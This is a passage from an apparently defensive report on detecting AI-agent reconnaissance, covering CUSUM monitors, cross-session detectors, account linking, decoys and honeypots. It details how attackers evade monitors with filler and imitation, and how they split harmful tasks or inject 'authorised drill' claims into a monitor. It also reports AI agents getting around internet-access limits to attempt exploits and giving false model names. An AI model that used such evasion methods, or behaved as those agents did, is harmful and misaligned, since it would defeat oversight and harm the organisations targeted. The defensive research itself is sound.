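Here f is the accepted rate of false alarms, and D measures how much the records of a week with the attack differ from those of a week without it. If f is 1%, ln(1/f) is about 4.6, so detection takes ten weeks when D is 0.46 and a hundred weeks when D is 0.046. Imperfect imitation of ordinary use therefore delays detection but doesn't prevent it, and detection helps the retailer only if the attacker is still probing by then.

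Imitation also limits what an attacker learns, because messages sent to look ordinary collect little useful information. In an early test, *Fraternal Twins* (2017) considered an attacker who sent 40 cover queries for each query that helped copy a model. Khilar measured what the attacker gained by using fifty accounts, each about as busy as a typical user's, to collect answers, training a small model on them, and testing that model on school maths problems. The detection figures below are for Khilar's most robust monitor.

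| Content of 3,000 queries | Points gained on the maths test | How often the monitor detected the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Maths questions from a published dataset | 10.4 | Every week |
| The same, with half replaced by ordinary users' prompts | 7.6 | 50–96% of weeks |
| Maths problems rewritten to resemble users' prompts | 4.4 | Evaded detection |
| Real users' prompts, half of them about maths | 2.2 | At most 4% of weeks |

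The campaigns that escaped every monitor kept at most 42% of the gain. This is weak evidence that evading detection generally reduces the gain, because it comes from one small model and one maths test, and some of the differences amount to a few problems out of 400. The attackers' accounts also made up 14 to 50% of all the accounts monitored. When their share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no monitor that was sensitive and had an acceptable rate of false alarms, so attackers at that share have no reason to give up some of the gain to imitate ordinary users.

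When the small model already had the skill and only needed to learn the format of the answers, a hundred queries were enough, and disguised queries worked as well as plain ones. Reconnaissance is probably closer to this case, since learning the retailer's refund limit takes a few queries, while learning maths from another model's answers takes thousands. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a related advantage for attackers, who can split a harmful task into small requests that each look innocent.

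The invented example shows how little extra work imitation can take. A prober who needs to ask 20 questions about tools, at most one per session, needs about 33 sessions if he asks in 60% of them. At 45%, he needs about 44 sessions, a third more, but the TV of each one halves, so the retailer would have to link about 40 sessions instead of ten to reach the same accuracy. At 30%, he needs about 67 sessions, twice as many as at 60%, and leaves nothing to detect.

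How much an attacker is limited by imitating ordinary customers depends on what he wants to know. Customers ask what an agent can do, so he can ask that at their rate without standing out. But they almost never ask for a payment tool's raw output, as Amit's attacker did, so imitating them can't hide that request. The retailer therefore has the best chance of detecting reconnaissance that relies on questions no customer needs to ask.

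An attacker who has customers doesn't need to write convincing messages, because he can forward theirs. Khilar cites a case from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) in which someone forwarded almost 300,000 requests from customers through 5,380 accounts in ten days, or about six per account per day. If such traffic matches that of ordinary users in every respect, no monitor can detect it from the queries alone, though Khilar didn't test this. Forwarding would help less with reconnaissance, because the attacker needs answers to his own questions, but he could hide those questions among the forwarded requests.

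### Changing the records

The limit applies to one set of records, so the retailer can avoid it by collecting different ones. The default trace leaves out message text, so TV between sessions that differ only in their questions is close to 0. Recording the messages raises TV even if clients behave the same way. For essays, Garland suggests looking at drafts or questioning students in person. Tavakkoli and colleagues suggest adding context, such as stronger authorisation, or disclosing less. Disclosing less reduces what probers can learn before anyone notices them, though it doesn't make them easier to identify.

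Context can also help with the problem that probing is rare. Suppose 40 of the 50 probing sessions come from accounts less than a day old, and such accounts produce only 2,000 of the 100,000 sessions. If the detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate ran only on those 2,000 sessions, it would raise 36 true alarms and about 20 false ones. It would miss the ten probing sessions on older accounts, and it would work only until attackers learned to let their accounts age before probing.

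## Adding up weak signals across requests and accounts

To detect a prober from a series of unremarkable messages, the retailer needs a rule for combining weak evidence and a way to decide which requests belong together, and the rule is the easier of the two.

### Query sequences against classifiers

Detectors of this kind first protected classifiers, models that assign a label such as "stop sign" to an image. Someone who wants to copy a classifier, or to find a small change to an image that fools it, usually has to send many related queries. *PRADA* (2018) tests whether the distances between one client's queries follow a normal distribution, as they tend to in ordinary use. Attackers can restore the normal distribution by adding dummy queries, but hiding 6,680 attack queries against a traffic-sign classifier took 41,160 dummy queries, about six for each attack query.

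Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, argued that remembering past queries gives the defender an advantage that earlier defences had not used. *Blacklight* (2020) stores compact fingerprints of queries and uses them to find new queries that are nearly identical to old ones. It often needed only a handful of queries to detect attacks that require thousands. Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, defeated four such defences, including Blacklight, with attacks that adapted to them. According to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), a newer detector forces the same adaptive attack to add so much noise to the image that the attack no longer serves its purpose.

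Most of these methods depend on attackers sending near-copies of the same query. They work well against someone testing the retailer's refund limit, whose claims differ only in the amount, but less well against someone mapping the agent, whose questions about tools and documents share little wording. To detect mapping, the retailer has to score each message for suspicion and add up the scores.

### Cumulative sums

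Cumulative sum detection, or CUSUM, is a way of adding up scores that statisticians developed in the 1950s for monitoring industrial production. The monitor divides traffic into windows, such as one account's messages on one day, and gives each window a suspicion score. It then updates a running total:

C = max(0, previous C + score − 0.5)

The 0.5 is an allowance, which the retailer sets somewhat above the score of a typical harmless window. Windows below the allowance reduce the total and windows above it increase it. The total can't fall below zero, so a long innocent history earns an attacker no credit for later. When C passes a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm. Here is an invented example with a threshold of 1.2:

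| Window | Score | Calculation | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0 + 0.7 − 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.2 + 0.9 − 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0.5 + 1.1 − 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.1 + 0.8 − 0.5 | 1.4 |

The fifth window raises the alarm, although no single score passes 1.2.

The time to an alarm depends on how far the attacker's average score exceeds the allowance. At an average of 0.8, the total grows by 0.3 per window and reaches 1.2 after four windows. At 0.55, it grows by 0.05 per window and takes 24 windows. An attacker who stays below 0.5 on average will rarely trigger the alarm. He can also avoid it with filler. If he alternates a probing window that scores 0.9 with an ordinary one that scores 0.1, the total rises to 0.4 and falls back to zero each time. Lowering the allowance would catch him, but it would also let the totals of slightly unusual customers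 gradually rise.

### The SwarmReconGuard experiment

The retailer can keep one total per account or a single total for all its traffic. Tavakkoli and colleagues tested the single total in SwarmReconGuard. It is suited to detecting attackers who spread their requests over so many identities that no account has a history worth examining.

The experiment used an imitation city service on an isolated network, with three harmless things to discover: which ticket numbers exist, how many permits begin with a given pair of characters, and technical details on a diagnostic page. The detectors received only boundary telemetry from the service's gateway.

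The experiment has eleven scenarios. Four are harmless: ordinary use of popular pages, legitimate diagnostics, broad but independent exploration, and bulk access. The other seven are attacks, and the detectors trained on only two of them. In one, the identities explore at random without coordinating. In the other, they divide the service among themselves to avoid duplicate work. The five unseen attacks are variations that appear only in the test:

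- The identities never use the diagnostic page.
- Each identity roughly matches an ordinary user's habits, while the group still divides the work.
- The identities mix in requests for popular pages.
- They pause between requests.
- They make up only 20% of an otherwise harmless population.

Tavakkoli and colleagues ran every scenario ten times each with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 identities. Each identity sent three requests. The 440 runs produced about 3.7 million requests in total.

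They trained the detectors on 72 recorded streams of traffic and set the alarm thresholds on 299 other streams, all harmless. For each detector, they noted the highest score in each of the 299 streams and used the third-highest of these as the threshold. If later traffic resembles these streams, about 1% of harmless streams should raise an alarm. Setting the thresholds on the test streams instead would make the detectors look better than they are.

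The detectors scored the traffic in windows of up to 64 requests. The Gaussian likelihood-ratio detector describes harmless windows and known attack windows with bell curves, and then asks which description fits a new window better:

Λ = log P(window | known attack) − log P(window | harmless)

Λ is positive when the window looks more like the known attacks than like harmless traffic. The experiment's plain CUSUM adds up a version of Λ adjusted for how busy the service is. It doesn't subtract an allowance, because Λ should be negative on average for harmless traffic, which lowers the total.

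The hybrid score averages three standardised measures: the adjusted Λ, a measure from a graph of which identities visit which parts of the service, and a hand-weighted score for systematic exploration, which rises when requests cover new ground in even steps. Hybrid CUSUM adds up this average with an allowance of 0.5, as in the worked example.

### Known and unseen attacks

| Detector | Known attacks detected (80 runs) | Unseen attacks detected (200 runs) | All attacks detected | Harmless runs flagged |
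|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-weighted score | 93.75% | 7.5% | 32.1% | 1 of 160 |
| Gaussian likelihood ratio | 100% | 3.0% | 30.7% | 0 of 160 |
| CUSUM | 75.0% | 20.5% | 36.1% | 2 of 160 |
| Hybrid CUSUM | 48.75% | 21.5% | 29.3% | 1 of 160 |

The Gaussian detector learned to recognise two reconnaissance methods and detected almost no attacks that used another. CUSUM had the best overall detection rate, 36.1%, with a false positive rate of 1.25%. It detected fewer known attacks than the Gaussian detector but about seven times as many unseen ones, though it still missed four out of five unseen attacks. The overall rates depend on the mix of runs, so the columns for known and unseen attacks are more informative.

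The number of identities used in an attack affected detection more than the table suggests. Hybrid CUSUM detected none of the attacks that used 10 or 100 identities, 31.4% of those that used 1,000, and 85.7% of those that used 10,000. The published totals imply that at that largest size it detected 40 or 41 of the 50 unseen attacks. This is the study's most encouraging result because it means enough accumulated evidence can largely make up for not having seen an attack before.

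The amount of traffic probably explains much of the improvement. Ten identities sent 30 requests, which filled about two windows, so there was almost nothing to add up. Ten thousand identities sent 30,000 requests, which filled at least 470 windows. Since every identity sent three requests, the experiment can't separate the effect of more identities from that of more traffic. More traffic didn't help every detector. Plain CUSUM detected 52.9% of attacks by 100 identities, 34.3% of those by 1,000 and 57.1% of those by 10,000.

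The smallest runs are the most relevant to the retailer because an attacker can learn a refund limit and a list of tools in far fewer than 30 messages. With 30 requests, neither CUSUM detector caught anything.

The graph made the hybrid worse. Tavakkoli and colleagues removed each component in turn from the version of the hybrid that judges windows one at a time. Without the graph, it detected 28.9% of attacks instead of 8.2%, but it also raised one false alarm in 160 harmless runs. They had expected the pattern of who visits what to expose coordination, and concluded that their way of describing the graph needs more work. They didn't repeat the test on hybrid CUSUM, which might also do better without the graph.

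### Exposure before detection

An alarm is of little use if the attacker has already learned what he came for. Exposure before detection measures how much he had learned by the time of the alarm. SwarmReconGuard calculates it as the share of the service's discoverable items that the clients had collectively reached by then.

Averaging this figure over detected attacks alone is misleading, because a detector can score better by missing the difficult ones. Suppose one detector catches all ten attacks, each after the attackers have seen 20% of the service. Another catches one attack at 2% and misses nine, which each reach 50%. The second detector's average exposure before detection is 2%, which looks ten times better than the first's 20%. Tavakkoli and colleagues therefore also report exposure "at alarm or end", which counts each missed attack at its final exposure. On this measure, the second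 detector scores about 45%, while the first stays at 20%.

By this measure, the differences between their detectors were modest. Average exposure was 4.89% for CUSUM, 5.69% for hybrid CUSUM and 6.15% for the Gaussian detector. Part of the reason is presumably that small groups can't reach much of the service even if nobody stops them.

The delays differed more. The median time to an alarm was 1.1 seconds for CUSUM and 35.7 seconds for hybrid CUSUM. Hybrid CUSUM had a high detection rate in the largest runs, but the service handled about 260 requests a second in those runs, so a 36-second delay corresponds to more than 9,000 requests, nearly a third of the whole attack.

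Coverage also treats every item as equally valuable. At the retailer, an attacker might gain more from the £50 limit than from everything else the agent could tell him. Tavakkoli and colleagues suggest that each service define the point at which harm begins and measure whether the alarm comes before it. If harm begins with a single answer, adding up evidence can't raise the alarm early enough.

### Limits of the experiment

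SwarmReconGuard used scripted clients and one synthetic city service, with no AI agent as the target, so nobody yet knows whether the results transfer to agents. A gateway can easily count which ticket numbers clients have requested from such a service, but plain-language questions to an agent have no such numbers. The retailer would first need a model to infer what the sender of each message is trying to find out, and that model's mistakes would carry over into the total.

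In the laboratory, the detectors also received the start and end of each run. Real traffic has no such markers, and a total kept for months has more opportunities to cross the threshold by chance than one kept for a few minutes.

There were no false alarms at the largest size, but only 40 harmless runs were tested. If the true false positive rate were 7%, 40 runs would still produce no false alarms about 5% of the time. Even that rate might not be a problem for the retailer. At 10,000 conversations a day with three messages each, the retailer would take a full day to produce as much traffic as one of the largest runs, so a 7% rate per run would mean one false alarm every two weeks.

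However, these detectors score everyone's traffic together, so the retailer would learn from an alarm that someone was probably exploring its agent, but not which accounts to investigate.

### Adding up one account's sessions

Recent work on language-model services mostly analyzes requests grouped by account. It examines harmful projects split into innocent-looking requests, which are similar to reconnaissance but not the same. These studies test whether adding up evidence works when the service knows which sessions belong together.

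Brown and colleagues first had a monitor read each user's most recent requests. Attackers defeated it with filler, which pushed the incriminating requests out of view. The improved monitor keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, and a language model judges them together. With the larger of two models, this raised the AUC from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. With the smaller one, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Filler still increased false positives considerably for every detector they tested.

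Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, replace the suspicion score with a checklist. Experts list the components that an attack requires. After each session, a language model reads only the assistant's output and marks which components the user obtained. The marks accumulate:

V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR v_n

Each v is a list of ones and zeros for one session, and V has a one wherever any session had one. Magnet flags the user when V contains a fixed share of the components for any attack. For the retailer, the components might include the refund limit, the name of the refund tool, the format of a payment record and the checks the tool performs. Reading the agent's answers makes sense for detecting reconnaissance, because an attacker can make a question look innocent, but what he learns depends on the answer.

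Isak and Dressman tested Magnet on 336 scenarios. Judging sessions separately detected 44.6% of attacks, while Magnet detected 75.0%. A rival method that kept the 20 most suspicious messages reached 72.0%, so most of the improvement came from looking across sessions rather than from the checklist. The checklist held up better when an attacker repeated one session's messages 25 times to crowd out the rest, with Magnet detecting 66% of attacks and the rival method 43%. The results vary erratically at lower levels of repetition, so the exact size of this advantage is uncertain.

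Unlike a cumulative sum, the checklist never goes down. An attacker can't lower it with filler, but an honest customer's marks also build up over years of shopping. Suppose that each visit gives a customer a 10% chance of learning each of four items, independently. The chance that she has learned at least three of them is about 0.4% after one visit and over 90% after 20. The retailer could let old marks expire, but a patient attacker could then wait for them to do so. Magnet also has the same weakness as signature detection, because it depends on experts having listed the attack in advance.

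*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) describes the test closest to the retailer's situation. The test covers 26 kinds of attack on agents in seven roles, including customer support. In the "mosaic attack", an attacker asks a long series of harmless questions whose answers together reveal something confidential, such as an organisation chart or the structure of a database. The test also has harmless cases, including 14 ordinary ones and 14 designed to look like attacks, such as a long run of routine approvals followed by one more request.

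Azarafrooz gave the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, three different views of each case. In a second version of the test, another model reworded each suspicious session until the session passed inspection on its own or the attempts ran out.

| What the model reads | Attacks detected | After rewording | False alarms, ordinary cases | False alarms, attack-like cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
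| All sessions in one log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| The 50 highest-ranked messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The model did worse when it read full logs than when it read a selection of messages, even though every log fit in its context window. In the original version, it missed the mosaic attack in the full log but detected it from the 50 selected messages. The rewording specifically targeted the session-by-session view, so the drop in the first row was to be expected.

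With only 14 cases, three false alarms are compatible with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from about 5% to 50%. All the cases are synthetic, and the sessions in each were already grouped, which a real service would have to do itself.

A language model that reads customers' messages is also open to prompt injection. Azarafrooz's benchmark includes attacks that split an instruction across several sessions, so it is complete only when the monitor joins them into one log. In other attacks, the attacker claims in the final session that the earlier ones were an authorised drill, and the benchmark counts a miss if the monitor then drops its alarm. The retailer should confirm any such test with the person said to have authorised it.

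### Linking accounts

Magnet and the monitor from Brown and colleagues assume that each attacker uses one account. When an attacker uses several, Isak and Dressman suggest linking the accounts through things that are harder to obtain in large numbers, such as payment methods, devices, authentication tokens and network addresses.

Anthropic has used several of these signals on real traffic. It traced roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three companies through network addresses, technical details of the requests, and in some cases information from partners who had seen the same actors. In one campaign, the accounts shared payment methods and sent identical traffic patterns at coordinated times. Another campaign used several types of account, which made the coordination harder to detect. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying traffic with unrelated customers'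 requests.

This shows that a provider can link accounts on a large scale, but not how reliably, since Anthropic gives no error rates and can't count the campaigns it missed. The campaigns also left a lot of evidence, averaging more than 650 exchanges per account, whereas someone probing the retailer's agent might leave only three.

Linking too many requests together is also harmful. If the retailer treats 20 strangers in the same office as one person because they share a network address, their checklist marks add up just as the loyal customer's do over 20 visits. Most such groups would soon look like attackers. A shared payment card is much better evidence that requests come from the same person, but a visitor who only asks questions never has to provide one.

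Where there is no account data, the monitor can try to link requests by their content. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, do this in three steps:

1. TwinGate turns each request into two lists of numbers, one for its literal meaning and one for its likely purpose. Training places fragments of the same malicious project close together in the second list, even when their wording has nothing in common.
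2. If the literal meaning nearly matches an earlier request, TwinGate repeats its earlier decision. This stops a popular harmless question from becoming suspicious through repetition.
3. Otherwise, it blocks the request if its purpose is close to that of any earlier request from anyone.

TwinGate blocked at least one request in about 77% of malicious projects, with a false positive rate below 0.2%. The first block came at request 2.65 on average, so the attacker had usually received one or two answers by then. Requiring two earlier matches instead of one delayed the average first block to request 3.40 and lowered the detection rate to 73%.

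Blocking at the third request may be early enough to stop a project that needs all its pieces, but it may be too late for reconnaissance, because a single answer can contain the refund limit. The retailer also has no collection of malicious projects to train on like the 8,681 that Sun and colleagues assembled, and training can't separate customers from probers who ask the same question. At 30,000 messages a day, a false positive rate of 0.2% would mean blocking about 60 harmless ones.

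*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later study with the same first author, concludes that an effective defence needs additional evidence or controls, such as reliable links between identities or a cost for creating new ones.

Linking also puts customers' privacy at risk. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) warns that searching histories across sessions means retaining sensitive conversations, but some methods retain much less than others. A cumulative sum needs one number per account, and a checklist needs a few ones and zeros, so the retailer could update either when a message arrives and then delete the text. The monitors that keep each user's most suspicious messages can't delete that text. But if the retailer keeps only the total, the employee who receives the alarm will have no conversation to read when deciding whether it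 is real.

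## Decoys, limited disclosure and identity checks

Adding up evidence takes time, and an attacker may need only one answer. The retailer can also change what a prober encounters, by planting decoys or disclosing less. Decoys that customers have no reason to touch will make probers' records differ more from customers', which makes more accurate detection possible. Limiting disclosure will make some probing fail even when nobody notices it.

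### Why contact with a decoy is strong evidence

A decoy is a fake item inside a real system, such as a password that opens nothing. *PHANTOM* (2026), a study of fake credentials, cites the researcher Spitzner as describing four kinds of decoy: user accounts, files, database records and credentials. An agent's owner can also add fake tools or run a fake MCP server as a honeypot.

*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) repeats the usual argument for decoys, that any contact with one is suspicious by construction. The benefit is easiest to see when probing is rare. If a decoy attracted 20% of the probers in the earlier example of 100,000 sessions, 50 of them probing, and one ordinary session in 100,000, it would raise ten true alarms and about one false one, so roughly 91% of its alarms would be real. The detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate caught 45 probers, but only 4%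 of its alarms were real. The decoy's advantage depends almost entirely on ordinary users leaving it alone. If one ordinary session in 1,000 touched it, only about 9% of its alarms would be real.

For fake credentials, *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) gives the chance that an attacker who picks one at random triggers an alarm:

P(alarm) = k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

Here k is the number of fake credentials, m is the number of real ones, and β is the chance that the monitor misses the use of a fake one. With one real key, four fake ones and a perfect monitor, the chance of detection is 80%. The formula assumes that the attacker can't tell real credentials from fake ones. If a nearby file shows which key the refund service uses, he will take that one and the chance of detection falls towards zero.

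*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a detector that adds fake tools, with names suggesting administrator powers, to an agent's list. It treats any call to one as proof of prompt injection, with 100% precision, on the assumption that no harmless request would lead to such a call. If the retailer adds a fake tool for raising the refund limit, a shopper who asks what the agent can do may learn about it without triggering an alert. The detector responds only when the agent calls the tool, so it misses anyone who just collects a list of tools. A refund-limit tool would also be a poor decoy because an honest customer with an expensive broken kettle might well ask the agent to use it.

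### Experiments with automated attackers

Recent experiments have tested decoys on attackers that are AI agents. The targets were web services, so the results apply more to the retailer's gateway, MCP server and hosting than to its chat window.

In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) built a small records service with a debugging page that leaked a real access key. The first version had decoys elsewhere on the service, including a backup file with a fake key. An agent running a small local model ignored all the decoys, took the real key and exported the records in six requests. This happened in both sessions with decoys. Two sessions are too few to give a rate, but the reason is clear enough, since an attacker who has already found a way in has no need to explore.

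Ghifiardi then put the fake key where the real one had been and compared three versions of the service, with 20 sessions each:

| Debugging page | Sessions in which the agent exported the records | Sessions in which the service identified and blocked the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 | 0 |
| Returns an error | 0 | 0 |
| Returns a fake key | 0 | 19 |

All the prevention came from closing the leak. The decoy added detection, which is still useful because an error page doesn't show who was looking for the key. But Ghifiardi told the agents where to look, so the 19 out of 20 result can't be used to estimate how many attackers would find a decoy. The model was also far weaker than those available to a serious attacker.

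Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, tested a more ambitious arrangement against stronger attackers:

1. Before any attack, a language model reads the application's source code, predicts where attackers will strike, and designs fake pages, addresses and credentials.
2. A router watches each client. It treats a client as an attacker if the client touches a decoy or sends an attack to one of the predicted places.
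3. From then on, the router sends that client's requests to an isolated copy of the application.

An attacking agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 compromised the real application in 26 of 40 tasks without this defence and in five with it. ARTEX, an attack framework that criminals and spies have used in real intrusions, went from 20 successes in 40 tasks to none, although only 31 of the defended runs were valid. On 20 new tasks, its successes fell from 15 to none. The router typically identified ARTEX after five or six requests, and ARTEX broke into the copy in about half of the defended runs.

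The results are impressive, but they don't show how much of the protection came from decoys. The router identified ARTEX in 17 of the 31 valid runs because it had attacked a predicted weak point, and in the other 14 through decoys or fake addresses. Roh and colleagues also didn't test a version that simply blocked the same clients. In the experiments, the router could always distinguish the attacker's requests from others. They concede that an attacker who changed identity in a real deployment would start again as a new client.

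### Mistaken contact and recognition

Decoys depend on legitimate users ignoring them, which is less certain when the users are agents. In one of Ghifiardi's later tests, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but opened the debugging page, chose the fake key it found there, and was blocked. In another test, a legitimate agent with a different model saw the fake key and left it alone. Two runs can't establish how often this happens. Ghifiardi recommends a response that is easy to reverse, such as the 15-minute block in these tests.

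Roh and colleagues ran a harmless crawler after each defended run, and the router never misclassified it as an attacker in 117 runs. This result offers limited reassurance because the crawler only followed links and never logged in, searched or uploaded anything. Decoy documents could also cause false alarms for the retailer. Its search step selects passages by their similarity to a question, so an unusual but honest question could retrieve a fake document without the customer knowing it existed. An alarm based on retrieval alone would therefore be weak evidence of reconnaissance.

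Attackers can also learn to recognise decoys. *Rouxii* (2026) compared two versions of an attacking agent that differed only in their prompt. The version told how to spot honeypots identified them 97% of the time, compared with 19% for the other. It mistook the real service for a honeypot in 0.7% of cases. The honeypots were published programs with known characteristics, so a decoy made for one company might be harder to spot.

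Even a simple fake model server takes effort to make realistic. Elzer and colleagues had to slow down their fake Ollama servers because they replied faster than real ones. Visitors also sent more than 31,000 arithmetic questions, and the more elaborate version of the honeypot calculates the answers to simple ones. Hammouchi and Lenzini's decoy answers from a fixed stock of 40 to 60 replies with small random changes, so a persistent visitor could eventually notice the repetition.

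But an agent can recognize one decoy and miss another. Roh and colleagues found that ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks with decoys. In five of those reports, it correctly described something else as a decoy. The agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs.

Only decoys can give the retailer some evidence of passive reconnaissance in its own records. If the retailer lists a fake MCP server in a public registry, it still can't see who reads the entry, but it can see who contacts the server afterwards. Some of those visitors will be research scanners. Decoys are also well suited to detecting a hijacked agent that is searching for passwords. They don't detect a shopper who asks about tools, tests the refund limit or identifies the model through conversation, because none of those activities requires using a decoy.

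Hammouchi and Lenzini's honeypot includes a fake MCP server that guides visitors through login and records their tool calls without carrying them out. Nobody used the credentials planted in the honeypot. Hammouchi and Lenzini explain that such credentials produce a signal only once they are in circulation, so a company has to leave them where thieves will look. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* warns that the untrusted text visitors write into a decoy enters the analysis. If the retailer uses a language model to investigate alarms, an attacker could include instructions for the model in that text.

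### Identifying the software behind an attack

A defender can fingerprint the model behind an attacking agent, just as an attacker can fingerprint the one behind the retailer's agent. The defender's task is harder because the defender can't question the attacker's model and sees only the requests and commands that reach its own systems. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with honeypots whose contents agents can reach only through behaviour that helps identify their model. The title refers to a biblical story in which people gave away their origin by how they pronounced a word.

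One of their honeypots is an MCP server that appears to hold access keys for electricity substations. To open a session, the client must name the model it uses, which the server presents as a normal part of the protocol. Agents often give false names first, usually those of retired models, so the server rejects common false names and the analysis uses the first name the server accepts. The client must then write several short documents, such as an entry for an operator's log. A classifier compares short sequences of letters in this text with samples from known models.

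Another honeypot identifies the harness, the software around the model, by three differences:

- Some harnesses hide parts of a password before the model sees it. If the agent later tries to log in with a shortened password, the form of the shortening points to the harness.
- The server leaves one request unanswered for 150 seconds. Harnesses give up or move on after different lengths of time.
- When a model asks for several checks at once, some harnesses send them together and others send them one by one.

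| What the defender infers | Evidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Model, out of 15 | The name the agent gives | 84–90% |
| Model, out of 15 | Its writing | 36–54% |
| Model, out of 15 | The name if acceptable, otherwise the writing | 90–92% |
| Harness, out of 4 | Passwords, delays and simultaneous requests | 92% |

Most of the accuracy in identifying models therefore comes from agents answering a direct question. Pasquini and colleagues tested a countermeasure by instructing six models to give a false name. Accuracy based on the stated name fell from 95% to 8%, while accuracy based on the writing fell only from 81% to 77%. These writing scores are higher than those in the table partly because the classifier had already seen each model, harness and task.

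The paper proposes trusting a stated name only if it belongs to one of the 15 models whose writing the classifier knows. This rule raised overall accuracy from 8% to 79% when the stated names were false. However, all three false names in the test belonged to models outside that set. An attacker who falsely claimed to be one of the 15 would defeat the rule.

The direct question worked much better than a hidden instruction. When the server required the model's name for entry, it got the true name in 14 of 15 runs. A published prompt injection asking for the same information got it in none of 30 runs. In the 21 injection runs that Pasquini and colleagues could analyse for suspicion, every agent recognised the injection, and 12 then called the server a trap.

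The reported accuracy is probably somewhat too high, because the traps were tuned on models from the same set of 15. In the harness test, one of the four harnesses ran only Claude Opus 5, so the model's habits may have helped to identify that harness. A small internet deployment has recorded real attacks. One was by a model outside the set, which the trap presumably identified from the name the agent gave.

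Knowing the model and harness helps a defender test its defences against software that attackers use, but it doesn't identify the person behind the attack, since thousands of people can run the same combination. The method also works only on automated attackers who want something from the honeypot. A person asking the retailer's agent about refunds would never encounter it, and the retailer couldn't reasonably require customers to write a log entry before tracking a parcel.

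### Activity in a third party's records

The best evidence of some probing is held by a third party. Cable, Chiu and colleagues searched the public records of urlquery.net, a service that opens web addresses for its users and checks them for threats (*Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Transluce, 2026). They found tens of thousands of queries apparently made by AI agents, which were using the service to get around limits on their internet access.

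The clearest activity began on 6 March 2026, and there were weaker signs from November 2025. In May and June, the agents tried to exploit flaws in the websites of a university library, the data provider Data USA and an Australian government health institute. Transluce published its findings on 23 September, more than six months after the first clear case. The findings show how long probing can go unnoticed when the evidence is in someone else's records, but they are not evidence of reconnaissance against AI agents, because the targets were websites and data providers.

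Cable and colleagues link two of the three attempts to a group of agents that OpenAI has confirmed as its own. They saw no sign that any attempt succeeded, but the public records are incomplete. The agents were doing ordinary research tasks and began trying exploits when normal requests for the data failed. This makes purpose harder to judge, because a target could face hostile probing even if no person had planned an attack.

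The retailer could search such services for its own web addresses, which might reveal a scan of its MCP server that someone had routed through a third party. The search would not reveal chat window conversations or private scans, and the results might arrive months too late to prevent anything.

### Limiting what the agent discloses

The retailer can also make probing less productive, most simply by shortening the agent's answers about itself. The agent can tell a customer that it helps with orders and refunds without naming its tools or data sources. Each question then reveals less, but many of the disclosures in Akamai's survey were things customers need to know. Someone could also still find the £50 limit by filing claims.

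Tool lists are easier to restrict. An MCP server can withhold its list until the client proves it has permission. *Exposed by Design* found that 91.8% of the internet-facing servers it tested didn't use OAuth, a common standard for granting such permission. Some of these may have used another form of authentication, so the share open to everyone may be lower.

How much hiding the tool list affects legitimate users depends on who is supposed to use the server. If a company offers a public tool, developers and their agents need to see what it does before signing up, and hiding the list makes the tool harder to find. The company could publish a short description and give the exact names and inputs only to authorised clients. The retailer's refund server has only one legitimate client, the retailer's own support agent, so hiding its list doesn't affect customers.

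This stops direct questions to the server, but the support agent has permission to read the list and may repeat it to a shopper. It would be better to give the agent only the tools that the current visitor may use. Before login, it would have only document search, so it couldn't reveal the refund tool's details even under prompt injection. Customers who aren't logged in would get less help, and an attacker with a real or stolen account would still see everything available to that account.

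A more flexible approach is an exposure budget, which limits how much one client can learn. The retailer would give each sensitive item a weight and add up the items a client has already obtained:

E = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_n v_n

Here w is the weight of an item, and v is 1 if the client has learned it and 0 if not. If the next answer would take E above the budget, the agent would decline to give it or pass the conversation to an employee. In an invented example, the refund limit has a weight of 4, the refund tool's name 3, the list of data sources 3 and the format of a payment record 5. With a budget of 5, a client could learn any one of these items but no more.

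An attacker with four accounts could learn all of the items. Tavakkoli and colleagues gave each simulated identity only three requests, so a budget of three items per identity would have stopped none of their attacks. A single budget for all visitors would prevent this, but one prober could use it up and leave honest customers without answers. Budgets therefore depend on linking accounts that belong to the same attacker, which is error-prone. They also can't protect an item that is dangerous to reveal on its own. If the refund limit must stay secret, its weight has to exceed the whole budget, so the agent can never tell anyone what it is.

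As with Magnet's checklist, loyal customers would gradually use up their budgets, and resetting the budgets would help a patient attacker. Tavakkoli and colleagues express the trade-off as a sum that the defender tries to keep small:

average exposure + α × false positive rate + β × loss of service

Exposure is measured when an alarm is raised, or at the end if none is, as in the experiment by Tavakkoli and colleagues. The weights α and β make the trade-off with false alarms and worse service explicit, but the defender still has to choose them according to how much each matters. The experiment tests only detection, so it does not estimate how much exposure a budget would prevent.

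### Checking a claimed identity

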